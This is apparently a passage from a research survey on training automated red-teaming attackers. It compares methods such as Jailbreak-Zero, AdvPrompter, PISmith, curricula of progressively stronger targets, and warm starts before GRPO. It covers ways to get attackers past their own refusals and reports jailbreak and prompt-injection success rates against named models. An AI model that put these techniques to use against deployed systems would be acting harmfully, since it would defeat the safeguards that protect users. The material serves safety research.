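| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

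Each new attacker succeeded about nine times in ten against the target it had just trained against. Retraining the target lowered the attacker's success rate to 59.0% in the first round and 51.5% in the second, but only to 74.0% in the third. On the dataset's own test prompts, the final target failed 7.0% of the time, down from 62.2%, so a developer who looked only at that fixed test would have thought the model nearly safe.

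The attacker's success rate also rose against Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was not used in the training, from 6.0% to 56.7%. The paper calls this a 50.66% increase, but it is an increase of 50.66 percentage points, or about ninefold.

It isn't clear why this attacker stayed ahead of its target when the one in MART did not. Diao and colleagues gave their attacker failures to learn from and new inputs every round, but they also trained their target on only 2,000 safety pairs per round, mixed with several times as many general pairs. After one round of training on the same data, the target failed on 67.9% of the test prompts with supervised fine-tuning and 21.4% with DPO. Their results for a MART baseline are identical to those for supervised fine-tuning, so both evidently come from the same experiment rather than a separate test of Ge and colleagues' system.

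### Jailbreak-Zero

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) started from short definitions of Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories, without any example attacks. Gemma-3-27B, an openly available assistant, drafted 20,000 prompts for each definition. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, answered each prompt five times, and the prompt counted as a success only if the judge, Llama Guard 3, flagged all five answers. Even so, 21.1% of the prompts succeeded on average.

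The paper's best-known results come from this kind of sampling, without training the attacker. For each harmful request in HarmBench, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, ranked them by how well they worked on small open models, and sent the best 30 to the real target. At least one of the 30 worked for 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both older models. Against GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, the success rate was only 14.0%.

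Hu and colleagues then used DPO to train the attacker on its own results. The preferred prompts had all five answers flagged, and the rejected prompts had at most three flagged. An earlier version of the paper introduces this phase as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the method it describes is also DPO.

They trained only on the nine categories where the untrained attacker had succeeded more than 10% of the time, and kept the other five for testing. Success rates rose two- to fourfold in both groups, so an attacker can improve on goals for which it has no successes to copy. However, the initial rates in those five categories may have been low because the target was resistant, not because the attacker refused. Beyond about 3,000 training pairs per category, results on the unseen categories got worse, which suggests that the attacker had begun to specialise in the categories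 it trained on.

Hu and colleagues also retrained a target on the attacks and gave the attacker new data from the retrained version. After two rounds, the trained attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the untrained attacker's fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. At 20,000 prompts per category, even a 13.7% success rate would leave about 2,700 successes to train on. Sampling on this scale avoids the shortage Ge and colleagues ran into, as long as the tester has the resources for it.

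### AdvPrompter

A search can also find the training examples. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacker to add a phrase to the end of a harmful request. The search builds the phrase piece by piece from continuations to which the attacker assigns high probability. It favours those that keep the phrase readable and make the target more likely to start a compliant answer. A buffer stores the best results, and training on them improves the attacker's suggestions for the next search. The method needs the target's output probabilities, which rules out direct training against many commercial models.

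The loop worked from scratch against most targets but not against the chat version of Llama 2, where at least one of ten prompts succeeded for only 7.7% of the test requests. Paulus and colleagues then gave the attacker a warm start on examples that the search had found against Vicuna-13b, a less resistant model, and the rate against Llama 2 rose to 46.1%. The warm start made almost no difference against Vicuna-7b, which was already easy to attack (85.6% with it, 87.5% without). The warm-started attacker had more training in total, which may explain part of the gain, but training on successes against an easy target does seem to help against a hard one.

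### Why filtering narrows the attacks

Suppose that 90% of the attacker's prompts use strategy A, which succeeds 10% of the time, and the other 10% use strategy B, which succeeds 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 prompts, the filter keeps 90 that use A and 5 that use B, so A makes up 94.7% of the training data. If the attacker reproduces these proportions, A makes up 97.3% of what the filter keeps in the second round. The odds in favour of A double each round because A succeeds twice as often.

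The attacker gains almost nothing from this shift. Its overall success rate rises from 9.5% to 9.7% and then 9.9%, and it can't pass 10% unless the prompts within a strategy get better. Meanwhile, B has dropped from one prompt in 10 to one in 37, even though it may expose a different weakness in the target. B can also disappear suddenly when batches are small. If the attacker writes only 100 prompts, ten of them use B, and there is a 60% chance that none of those succeeds and B drops out of the training data.

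A tester can set quotas, so that each strategy supplies a fixed share of the training examples. With equal shares, the attacker's success rate in the example would fall to 7.5%, but it would still use B. Quotas require more sampling, because only one prompt in 200 is a success that uses B. If the tester can ask the attacker for B directly, one prompt in 20 succeeds. Someone also has to label the strategies. Hu and colleagues take the same number of pairs from every hazard category, which preserves the range of harms but not of tactics.

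Deduplication needs no labels. Hu and colleagues repeatedly deleted one of the two most similar successful prompts in a category until 2,000 pairs remained. They measured variety by grouping up to 1,000 successful prompts per category by topic and counting the topics. The last column of the table shows how closely the prompts resemble those of real users.

| Attacker's training data, per category | Average success rate | Topics | Realism |
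|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| 2,000 pairs, chosen at random | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| 2,000 pairs left from 3,000 after deduplication | 54.9% | 216 | 0.441 |
| 2,000 pairs left from 5,000 after deduplication | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| As above, plus 1,000 pairs that favour realistic wording | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on random successes made the attacker much more effective and slightly less varied. Heavy deduplication lowered the success rate by less than four points and nearly doubled the number of topics, which looks like a very good trade. The topic count has two weaknesses. An untrained attacker has fewer successes to group in the difficult categories, so training on random successes may reduce variety more than the table shows. An attacker that applied a single tactic to hundreds of topics could also still score well.

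Fresh seeds change the attacker's inputs. In MART, each round's prompts are generated from the previous round's successes, so a topic with no successes in one round contributes no prompts to the next. Diao and colleagues instead return to the full dataset each time, which gives every type of attack another chance.

They give only weak evidence that this kept the prompts varied. They report that the attacker's prompts became less similar to the dataset, with average similarity falling from 0.41 to 0.35, but an attacker that repeated one new prompt could also score low on that measure. The prompts' average similarity to one another was 0.42 for the original attacker and 0.47 for all the rounds pooled, which suggests some narrowing. Lee and colleagues, whose method aims at variety from the start, also retrain their attacker on prompts it has collected.

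### How judge errors grow

The filter keeps whatever the judge labels a success, so the judge's mistakes become training data. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but mistakes that favour a particular kind of prompt grow from round to round, as strategy A did.

With the exercise goal, the target might sometimes recognise a crude injection, quote it to the user and explain that it has ignored it. A careless judge would see the words about daily exercise and wrongly count the response as a success. If crude prompts make up 1% of the attacker's output and fool the judge half the time, while the rest really succeed 10% of the time, the odds of a crude prompt grow fivefold each round. Their share rises from 1% to 5%, then 20%, then 56%. After three rounds the measured success rate has tripled, from 10% to 32%, but the real one has fallen from 9.9% to 4.4% because the attacker has learned to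 write injections that the target notices.

Repeated sampling doesn't fix this kind of error. Hu and colleagues asked people to check 140 prompts for which Llama Guard 3 had flagged all five answers. For 22 of them, no reviewer found a harmful answer. If the judge had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each safe answer, it would flag all five only once in 100,000 times. So either something about those prompts must have consistently triggered false alarms, or the judge applied the policy differently from the human reviewers. In either case, training the attacker on such prompts would make it write more of them.

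AdvPrompter has a similar problem in both its judge and its search. The default judge counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In one of Paulus and colleagues' examples, the attacker's added phrase turned a request for help with cyberbullying into a request for help recognising it. The target gave harmless advice, which the judge counted as a successful attack. The search can reward the same trick, because it scores only how the target's answer begins. When a GPT-4-based judge assessed the answers instead, the best-of-ten score against Vicuna-7b fell from 87.5% to 72.8%.

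Using one judge to filter and another to measure exposes such errors, since an attacker that has learned the first judge's mistakes will usually do worse with the second. In Hu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o and Claude, a classifier ranked the candidates and GPT-4o judged the final answers. Two people then reviewed 475 answers that GPT-4o had counted as harmful and agreed about 389 of them.

It is best for people to read the kept prompts and the target's answers before the attacker trains on them. In the exercise example, about 5% of the prompts the filter keeps in the first round are false successes. Someone who reads 100 kept prompts should find several false successes, and can then reword the judge's question and score the batch again.

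## Why does reinforcement learning stall at the start?

An attacker that bootstraps has nothing to copy until some of its prompts succeed, and reinforcement learning has much the same problem. Several recent attackers train with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO compares several attempts at the same goal and reinforces the better ones. The cold-start problem occurs when every attempt fails, leaving GRPO with nothing to reinforce.

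### How GRPO scores a prompt

For each goal, the attacker writes a group of K prompts. The target answers them, and the judge gives each answer a reward R, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each prompt an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

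Every token in a prompt gets that prompt's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, with limits that discourage large changes in a single step.

Suppose the attacker writes eight prompts for the exercise goal and one of them works. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful prompt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four of the eight work, the advantages are +1 and −1. Rare successes therefore get more reinforcement than common ones. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed.

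### How often a group is informative

Yin and colleagues, in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each prompt succeeds independently with probability p, all K succeed with probability p^K and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. That leaves

$$P(\text{informative}) = 1 - p^{K} - (1-p)^{K}$$

If an attacker refuses at rate r, and the prompts it does write succeed at rate s, then the probability p that an attempt succeeds is (1 − r)s. The table uses the 85% refusal rate that Owiredu-Ashley gave for GPT-4 and compares groups of eight with groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

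| Success per prompt sent (s) | Refusal rate (r) | Success per attempt (p) | Informative, K = 8 | Informative, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 85% | 3% | 22% | 86% |
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 1% | 85% | 0.15% | 1.2% | 9.2% |

Ending refusal makes a slow start fast against the weaker target. Against the stronger target it helps by a similar or larger factor, but most groups of eight still provide no learning signal. When p is small, the informative share is roughly Kp, so ending an 85% refusal rate can multiply it by at most 6.7. If only one sent prompt in a million succeeds, an attacker that never refuses still needs a million prompts, on average, for its first success. A warm start could also raise s by teaching better tactics, a separate benefit from ending refusal.

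At a success rate of 0.15%, the attacker has to write about 667 prompts for each success, even if the trainer uses larger groups.

The formula also overestimates the share of informative groups when an attacker's success varies by goal. Suppose the attacker always refuses 85% of the goals and never refuses the rest. With s at 20% and groups of eight, only 12% of groups are informative, compared with 22% when refusals fall at random, and none of the informative groups come from the refused goals. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that, for a given average success rate, uneven difficulty can only lower the informative share. They trained a model on school mathematics problems in groups of four. Based on the model's initial accuracy of about 25%, 32% of groups were expected to be uninformative, but in one logged run 69% were, mostly because all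 four answers were wrong.

### Learning from uniform groups

Nie and colleagues' model barely improved with groups of four, from 25.5% to 28.4%, but reached 81.7% with groups of eight. They also tried a fixed scale on which every success scores +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. That gave 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight.

With the fixed scale, a group of eight refusals, which GRPO ignores, would make the attacker less likely to refuse. But the attacker wouldn't learn what to write instead, and far more prompts are useless than good. Nie and colleagues show that groups of failures push the model towards success, on average, in proportion to the gradient of its success rate p, which is how much a small change in the weights would change p. When success is almost impossible, that gradient is usually close to zero too. They tested the method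 on mathematics problems, so its value for red-teaming is a guess.

Another remedy is to keep sampling until enough informative groups turn up. *DAPO* (2025) does this with "dynamic sampling", which discards groups whose samples all succeed or all fail and draws replacements. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this discards the hardest problems, and gives them more samples instead. If an attacker succeeds 0.15% of the time, dynamic sampling would keep about one in 84 groups of eight. Both methods use more queries to find successes that the attacker can already produce.

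### When successes are rare

GRPO can also fail when a few prompts do succeed. In *PISmith*, an earlier paper from the group behind *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write prompt injections against a model fine-tuned to resist them. The attacker's success rate was close to zero, and it overfitted to the few prompts that worked. Its output became repetitive before it had found a strategy that worked widely, which is another case of mode collapse.

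The PISmith method adds a bonus to GRPO that rewards the attacker for entropy, a measure of the randomness in its choice of tokens. The bonus is larger when successes are scarce, but it stops once entropy passes a cap, because unlimited randomness produces gibberish. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each success by up to five when few prompts in the group succeed. Ordinary GRPO gives one success in a group of 15 the same weight as the 14 failures combined. PISmith's multiplier in that case is about 4.5, so the success gets about 4.5 times the failures' combined weight.

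Averaged over 13 benchmarks, 5% of attempts succeeded with plain GRPO and 87% with PISmith. The success rate was 9% with the extra weight on successes but no entropy bonus, and 57% with the bonus but no extra weight. The bonus, which keeps the output varied, evidently mattered more, and the extra weight helped once there were successes to apply it to. However, plain GRPO also kept a KL penalty that PISmith drops, which may explain part of PISmith's gain.

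Neither addition can produce a first success. Multiplying an advantage of zero by five still gives zero, and the entropy bonus changes the attacker's weights without favoring better prompts. *Climbing the Hill* used PISmith to train attackers directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, and the attackers never succeeded against either. RL-Hammer, an earlier method that trains against an undefended model and the real target together, did no better.

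Those zeros probably arose because Luna and Terra resisted nearly everything the attacker wrote, not because the attacker refused to write attacks. The same starting attacker, a small Qwen assistant, learned useful attacks when it trained against GPT-5-nano, so it must have been writing real prompts at least some of the time.

### Climbing towards a stronger target

Yin and colleagues address this with a curriculum, training on easier problems before harder ones. They keep the attack goals, training data and algorithm fixed and change only the target. The attacker trains against one model, then continues training from the same weights against a more robust one. The table shows the results on AgentDyn, another group's benchmark of tasks for AI agents, with ten prompts per test case.

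| Models the attacker trained against, in order | Tested against | Success per prompt | Success per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

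Success depended almost entirely on the choice of intermediate target. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of these models, was easy to attack, but training against it was poor preparation for attacking Luna. Training against GPT-5-nano was good preparation for Luna but not for Terra.

To choose the next target, Yin and colleagues freeze the attacker, test it against each candidate, and pick the most robust model on which it ever succeeds. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano had no successes in 1,800 attempts against Terra. After training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, spread over about 11 of the 180 cases. Most groups would still have been uninformative, but further training against Terra produced the 45.0% in the table.

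This comparison is good evidence that a few successes can be enough. It is weaker evidence for the rule that any non-zero rate is enough, because Yin and colleagues report before-and-after figures for only one stage. They also acknowledge that zero successes in 1,800 attempts doesn't prove the true rate was zero. If the attempts were independent, it could have been as high as about 0.17%.

The overall figures also include the cases the attacker trained on, which all came from AgentDyn's GitHub tasks. The success rate per case against Terra was 58.3% on those, 45.0% on everyday tasks and 31.7% on shopping tasks. Some of what the attacker learned therefore carried over to new kinds of task, but the attacker was less effective on them.

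A tester may not need to repeat all of the training for each new target. Without further training, the Terra attacker succeeded in between 21.8% and 95.4% of cases against six other models. Yin and colleagues then trained it against one of them, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, and its success rate per case rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. They had no budget to train it against GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, but it already succeeded in 7.3% of cases against that model, which may be enough for reinforcement learning to start from.

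An easy target could also help reduce the attacker's refusals, though Yin and colleagues don't test this. Suppose the attacker refuses 85% of the time, but 95% of the prompts it does send succeed. Almost all its failures would then be refusals, and 71% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. GRPO would therefore reward the attacker for cooperating, without any supervised examples. This would work only for goals that the attacker sometimes accepts.

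### What an easier task can teach

An attacker trained against an easy target can also learn habits that fail against a hard one. In the one case that Yin and colleagues examine closely, the attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini openly contradicted the user's request. More robust models learn to reject such contradictions, so the attacker then had to unlearn a tactic it had become very good at.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same problem in a puzzle unrelated to red-teaming. A small Qwen model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten points long. It never succeeded at first, and it failed to learn under four reinforcement learning methods, including one that encouraged varied answers and two that scored intermediate steps. When the training data also included an equal number of smaller graphs,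 with five branches of five points each, the model learned to solve the original puzzle with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Adding other kinds of easy graphs didn't work. When the extra graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then guess. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model had solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. A rising average during an attacker's training could hide the same failure, so testers should track success separately for each target.

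RL-Hammer uses a similar mixture, training on an easy target and a hard one together. It succeeded in 48% of attempts against the defended model in the PISmith experiments, but in none against Luna or Terra. The easy target, an undefended model, was perhaps too different from Luna and Terra for training on it to help, as with the two-branch graphs.

### Partial credit

Rewards for part of the task give the attacker something to learn from before its first success. The most common is a format reward, which the attacker earns when its output can be parsed. This helps an attacker that is close to writing usable prompts, but it can also dominate training. Suppose that all eight attacks in a group fail and seven of them are correctly formatted. The seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the other gets −2.65. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so these advantages are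 the same whether the format reward is 0.5 or 0.05. Until an attack succeeds, the attacker therefore trains only on format, and a smaller format reward does not weaken the updates. Once all eight attacks are correctly formatted but still fail, the advantages are zero and training stalls again.

Format rewards can also make it harder to find a good answer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared mathematics training with and without a strict rule for formatting the answer. The rule hindered a Llama model from early in training and a stronger Qwen model later. An attacker may need even more freedom to explore than a mathematics model, so it makes sense to require only the markers the software needs.

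Rewarding apparent compliance is riskier. *Learning to Inject* (2026) notes that a prompt can make an agent more likely to sound compliant without making it call the right tool. An attacker rewarded for compliant-sounding replies may never learn to trigger the right tool call.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, give partial credit in a different way, using a copy of the target with weakened safety training. A prompt earns nothing if the copy resists it, 1 if only the copy fails, and 2 if the real target fails too. If prompts beat the copy 20% of the time and the target 1% of the time, the share of informative groups of eight would rise from 7.7% to 83%. (Liu and colleagues used a different algorithm from GRPO, but it needs varied rewards too.)

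*AUTO-RT* also stops unpromising attempts early. Earlier systems often add rewards for variety and for staying on the goal, but Liu and colleagues found that when attacks nearly always fail, the attacker starts to optimize for those rewards instead of for successful attacks. *AUTO-RT* checks both properties before it queries the target. It penalizes prompts that fail either check without sending them, and rewards the rest only for what their attacks achieve. An attacker's refusal to write a prompt should fail the check for staying on the goal, so this could also discourage refusals.

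The table shows the average success of each method's best 100 strategies on goals it hadn't trained on.

| Target | Reinforcement learning alone | With early stopping | With the weakened copy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 32.0% | 36.5% | 40.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2% | 7.4% | 25.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.1% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 15.0% |

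The two additions worked much better together than separately on the first three targets, but made almost no difference on Llama 3. All the figures are somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues picked the best 100 strategies by their success on the same goals used for testing.

Early stopping can teach the attacker to be cautious. While every attack fails, prompts differ in reward only by whether they pass the checks, so the attacker may learn to write varied, relevant prompts that have no chance of working. The weakened copy is a more serious problem because training can favor attacks that never work on the target. A strategy that always beats the copy but never the target earns an average reward of 1, while one that beats both 30% of the time, and otherwise neither, earns 0.6.

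Liu and colleagues therefore choose a copy by making a series of progressively weaker ones and looking for prompts that work on one copy but not on a weaker one. Such reversals suggest that the weakening has disrupted the model's behaviour. The researchers use the last copy before these reversals become common, and find that weaker copies don't produce better attacks.

Partial credit can fail even when a capable model is used to assign it. Prakash and Buvanesh scored each of their model's intermediate steps by how much it helped a second model that could already solve the ten-branch puzzle most of the time. In one version, more than half the steps received a useful-looking score, and in another about half did. The model in training still never solved the puzzle, and it often ended up repeating the same characters until it ran out of space.

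## Does a warm start beat reinforcement learning alone?

With easier targets and partial credit, reinforcement learning can sometimes make progress without supervised examples. A warm start takes extra work because someone has to find or write the examples, so it is worthwhile only if it produces a better attacker than reinforcement learning alone. Testing this means training the same model with and without the supervised phase. Few papers do this, and *Jailbreak-R1* is the closest to a direct comparison.

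### Jailbreak-R1 with and without imitation

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an attacker in three stages. In the first stage, they picked 2,000 varied jailbreak prompts from the public WildTeaming collection. They showed each one to the untrained model with a new goal, and the model wrote its reasoning and a new prompt in the same style. They then trained the attacker on these outputs with supervised fine-tuning.

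The second stage is reinforcement learning without a target model. The attacker writes six prompts for a goal, and a small classifier checks whether each prompt still fits that goal. Prompts that don't fit get a reward of 0. The others get 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 for differing from the rest of the group.

The third stage is the first to use the target. A successful prompt earns 1 plus its variety bonus, and a failed prompt earns nothing. The attacker trains against three copies of the target with weakened safety training, starting with the one weakened most. When Guo and colleagues used the unweakened target instead, successes were too rare for the reward to rise steadily.

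A variant called Jailbreak-R1-Zero skips only the imitation stage. On HarmBench, its average success rate was 55.87%, against 65.19% for the full version.

| Target | Without imitation | With imitation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.0% | 76.5% | +5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 62.0% | +8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 31.0% | 36.0% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 30.5% | 47.0% | +16.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.0% | 65.5% | +12.5 |
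| Llama 3 8B | 42.0% | 58.5% | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.0% | 87.5% | +11.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.5% | 89.5% | −2.0 |

The rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 test goals. With that many goals, a difference of up to about 10 points on a single target could be chance. But the warm start did better on seven of the eight targets, so the choice of test goals probably doesn't explain the average gap. Random variation between training runs might explain it, and Guo and colleagues report no repeat runs that would rule this out.

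The warm-started attacker's prompts were also more varied, with an average diversity score of 0.98 against 0.86. But it needed more attempts per success, 2.05 against 1.72, out of a maximum of five. Its prompts may not have been worse, because if the average covers only the goals on which an attacker eventually succeeded, succeeding on harder goals will raise it. For example, the warm-started attacker would average 2.05 if it averaged 1.72 attempts on as many goals as the variant achieved and about four on each additional goal.

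### What did the examples add?

Refusal was probably not the main obstacle here. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the attacker refused, but the untrained model wrote the 2,000 examples itself, so it must have complied fairly often when asked for attack prompts. A missing learning signal is also an unlikely explanation, because both versions got one from the weakened targets.

The remaining explanations are the format and the attack strategies, and the examples taught both. WildTeaming's prompts contain tactics that people had already found, while the variant had to discover tactics itself, so the nine-point gain can't be credited to format alone.

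The examples seem to have taught the attacker how to plan. In a separate test, reasoning before writing helped after imitation training, but telling the untrained model to reason did not. Imitation training also raised success and variety before any reinforcement learning, while the exploration stage mainly reduced the number of attempts needed.

The training goals came partly from HarmBench, so both versions may have trained on some of the test goals. Any overlap probably inflates both success rates more than it affects the gap between them. But the warm-started version trained on 2,000 extra goals, and it may have benefited slightly more if these came from the same pool.

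Other groups measured lower success rates for the finished attacker. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) reports 27% against GPT-4o, compared with 62% in the original paper, but it allowed only one attempt and counted only answers with the highest harm score. Feng and colleagues measured an average of 51.5% across four open models. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) found that the successful attacks were relatively varied but too few to be very useful in practice. None of these groups tested the variant trained without imitation, so their results cast doubt on the reported success rate but not on the benefit of imitation.

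### Larger gaps in other studies

Feng and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their attacker, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 92.99% of the time with the warm start and 66.54% without it. They kept the judge and training budget the same, but made this comparison on only one target.

Their output format is unusually unforgiving. The attacker sends up to five messages, each with three marked parts, and training credits a successful attack only if all five can be parsed. If each message parses with an independent probability q, the chance that all five do is

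$$P(\text{all five parse}) = q^5$$

This is 3% when q is 50%, 59% when q is 90%, and 95% when q is 99%. An attacker that gets the format right half the time would therefore waste nearly all its early conversations, even if many of its messages were persuasive. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to this but don't report how often the attacker without a warm start produced valid messages.

For the warm start, an uncensored model with 405 billion parameters wrote 5,686 conversations. Feng and colleagues kept a conversation if every message parsed and named one of the 40 tactics, whether or not the attack worked. Of these studies, this one comes closest to teaching format alone. But the conversations were attacks on harmful goals, written by a model far larger than the attacker, so the attacker could also have learned how to carry out the tactics.

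A format reward did not replace the warm-start examples. An attacker with the format reward but no warm start did much worse than one with the warm start but no format reward, which succeeded 84.35% of the time.

*SABER* (2026) reports a smaller drop. It trains an attacker that calls tools to attack models that control robots. With reinforcement learning alone, the attack success rate was 5.8% lower than with a warm start first, and the attacker didn't improve reliably during training. It made fewer tool calls and smaller edits, which suggests it had learned to save effort rather than attack more effectively.

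Only *SEMA* (2026) names refusal as the cause when reinforcement learning alone fails. Its attacker, based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, learns stably if a self-tuning phase comes before reinforcement learning. Without that phase, it "consistently refuses" to write attack prompts and never learns any attacks.

The starting model may explain much of the difference between these results. The attackers in *Jailbreak-R1* and Feng and colleagues' study were Qwen models, and Feng and colleagues chose theirs partly for its comparatively mild safety training. *MAGIC* also found a Qwen model less likely to refuse than a Llama model. A warm start may determine whether training works at all for a model that nearly always refuses, while a model that refuses less may gain anywhere from a few points to a few dozen. However, the evidence on refusal comes from only two small Llama models, and newer models may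 behave differently.

The supervised phase remains common in recent work. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), for instance, trains its attacker on synthesised conversations before reinforcement learning.

### NVIDIA's attacker

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a 2026 paper from NVIDIA, describes no supervised phase. The researchers chose Qwen3-8B, a safety-trained assistant, to see whether such a model could become an effective attacker. Self-RedTeam also starts without a supervised phase.

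They trained it with GRPO in groups of five. An output from which the software couldn't extract a prompt earned −0.2, a well-formed prompt that failed earned 0, and a successful one earned 1. Suppose that a group contains one success, two failed attacks and two unparseable outputs. The mean reward is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.45, which gives these advantages:

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
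|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1 | +1.96 |
| Failed attack | 0 | −0.27 |
| Unparseable output | −0.2 | −0.71 |

A refusal in plain prose is unparseable, so training pushes against it more strongly than against an honest attempt that fails.

On the kinds of goal used in training, such as getting a target to produce insults or profanity, the success rate rose from 33.89% to 85%. On new kinds of goal, such as getting a target to write code that imports non-existent software packages, it rose from 20.87% to 29.35%. Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. But the researchers chose the first version as their best based on its results on the training goals, and a tester who had only those results would have made the same choice.

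The smaller gain on new goals may have several causes. A language model judged success on the training goals, using the same sets of questions that had provided the training reward. Success on the new goals was measured with detectors from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. These detectors rely mostly on fixed patterns and can miss real successes. On some new goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the attacker's instructions described a different behaviour from the one the detector checked for.

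The attacker may also have specialised in the training goals. It did best on them after three passes through the training data, but its success on some of the new goals peaked earlier. The NVIDIA researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The paper and its appendices give no count of attacker refusals, but the untrained model succeeded 33.89% of the time, so it refused at most about 66% of the time. At that success rate, about 87% of groups of five would contain both successes and failures if attempts were independent, so this attacker had plenty to learn from at the start.

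### Instructions in place of examples

The attacker may have started so well because its instructions were detailed. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, listed specific instances of each goal and ways to disguise a request. Each of the 36,220 training inputs contained a goal, an instance, a disguise and directions for laying out the answer. For the exercise goal, an input might specify a page of train times and suggest presenting the advice as a travel tip.

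The attacker therefore received a tactic and a format every time it wrote a prompt, whereas a warm start would have trained it on examples of both. The researchers call the untrained model a strong baseline because its instructions were so detailed. The 85% is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work without supervised examples, but it doesn't show that an attacker can succeed without being given tactics and formats.

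Detailed instructions have some advantages over a warm start. A tester can change them without retraining the attacker, and can ask for a particular tactic directly. But someone has to produce them for every new goal, and errors in them carry through to the attacks, as the zero scores showed. They may also fail to teach some skills, such as the planning that the attacker in *Jailbreak-R1* learned from examples.

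The results of the two studies are compatible. Jailbreak-R1-Zero succeeded more often on average than any of the earlier methods in its comparison, so reinforcement learning without imitation worked there too, though less well than with it. NVIDIA's 85% can't be compared with the full Jailbreak-R1's 65.19% because the goals, targets and judges were all different. NVIDIA also didn't train a warm-started version, which might have scored higher or reached the same level with fewer queries to the target.

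A small trial is more useful than either headline figure for choosing between the two approaches. A team can give the untrained attacker detailed instructions and sample a few hundred prompts. If most of them parse and some succeed, the team can start reinforcement learning immediately. If the attacker mostly refuses or breaks the format, a warm start is probably worth the work.

### Reinforcement learning can undo the warm start

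The attacker can also stop following its output format after a warm start. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 397 conversations, partly to teach it to mark its reasoning and its message separately. Almost all its outputs were valid afterwards, but during reinforcement learning the share of invalid outputs rose above 70%. Within 40 training steps, nearly every conversation contained an invalid message and the reward had fallen to almost zero.

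They suspect the penalty for failed attacks was responsible. About 60% of the early conversations failed, and GRPO makes every token in a failed conversation less likely, including markers the attacker had placed correctly. Their system also discarded invalid messages before the update, so training never penalised them directly.

To fix this, they let the update raise the probability of markers in successful conversations but not lower it in failed ones. Invalid conversations then stayed below 50% for most of training, and the reward rose steadily. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding correct format in every message, and their attacker kept to the format almost perfectly through 500 updates.

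If reinforcement learning erases the format that the examples taught, any comparison of training with and without a warm start will understate how useful the warm start could be. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning improved on the supervised phase alone against all 12 of their targets, but they report no attacker trained by reinforcement learning alone.

### The missing experiment

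None of these studies separates the value of learning the format from the value of learning how to attack. An experiment that did so would need at least three versions of the same attacker:

| Version | Supervised examples | What they could teach |
|---|---|---|
| No warm start | None | – |
| Format only | Plain prompts for harmless goals, such as recommending daily exercise | The markers and the attacker's role |
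| Full examples | Varied, effective prompts for the kinds of goal in the test | The same, plus tactics and cooperation on harmful goals |

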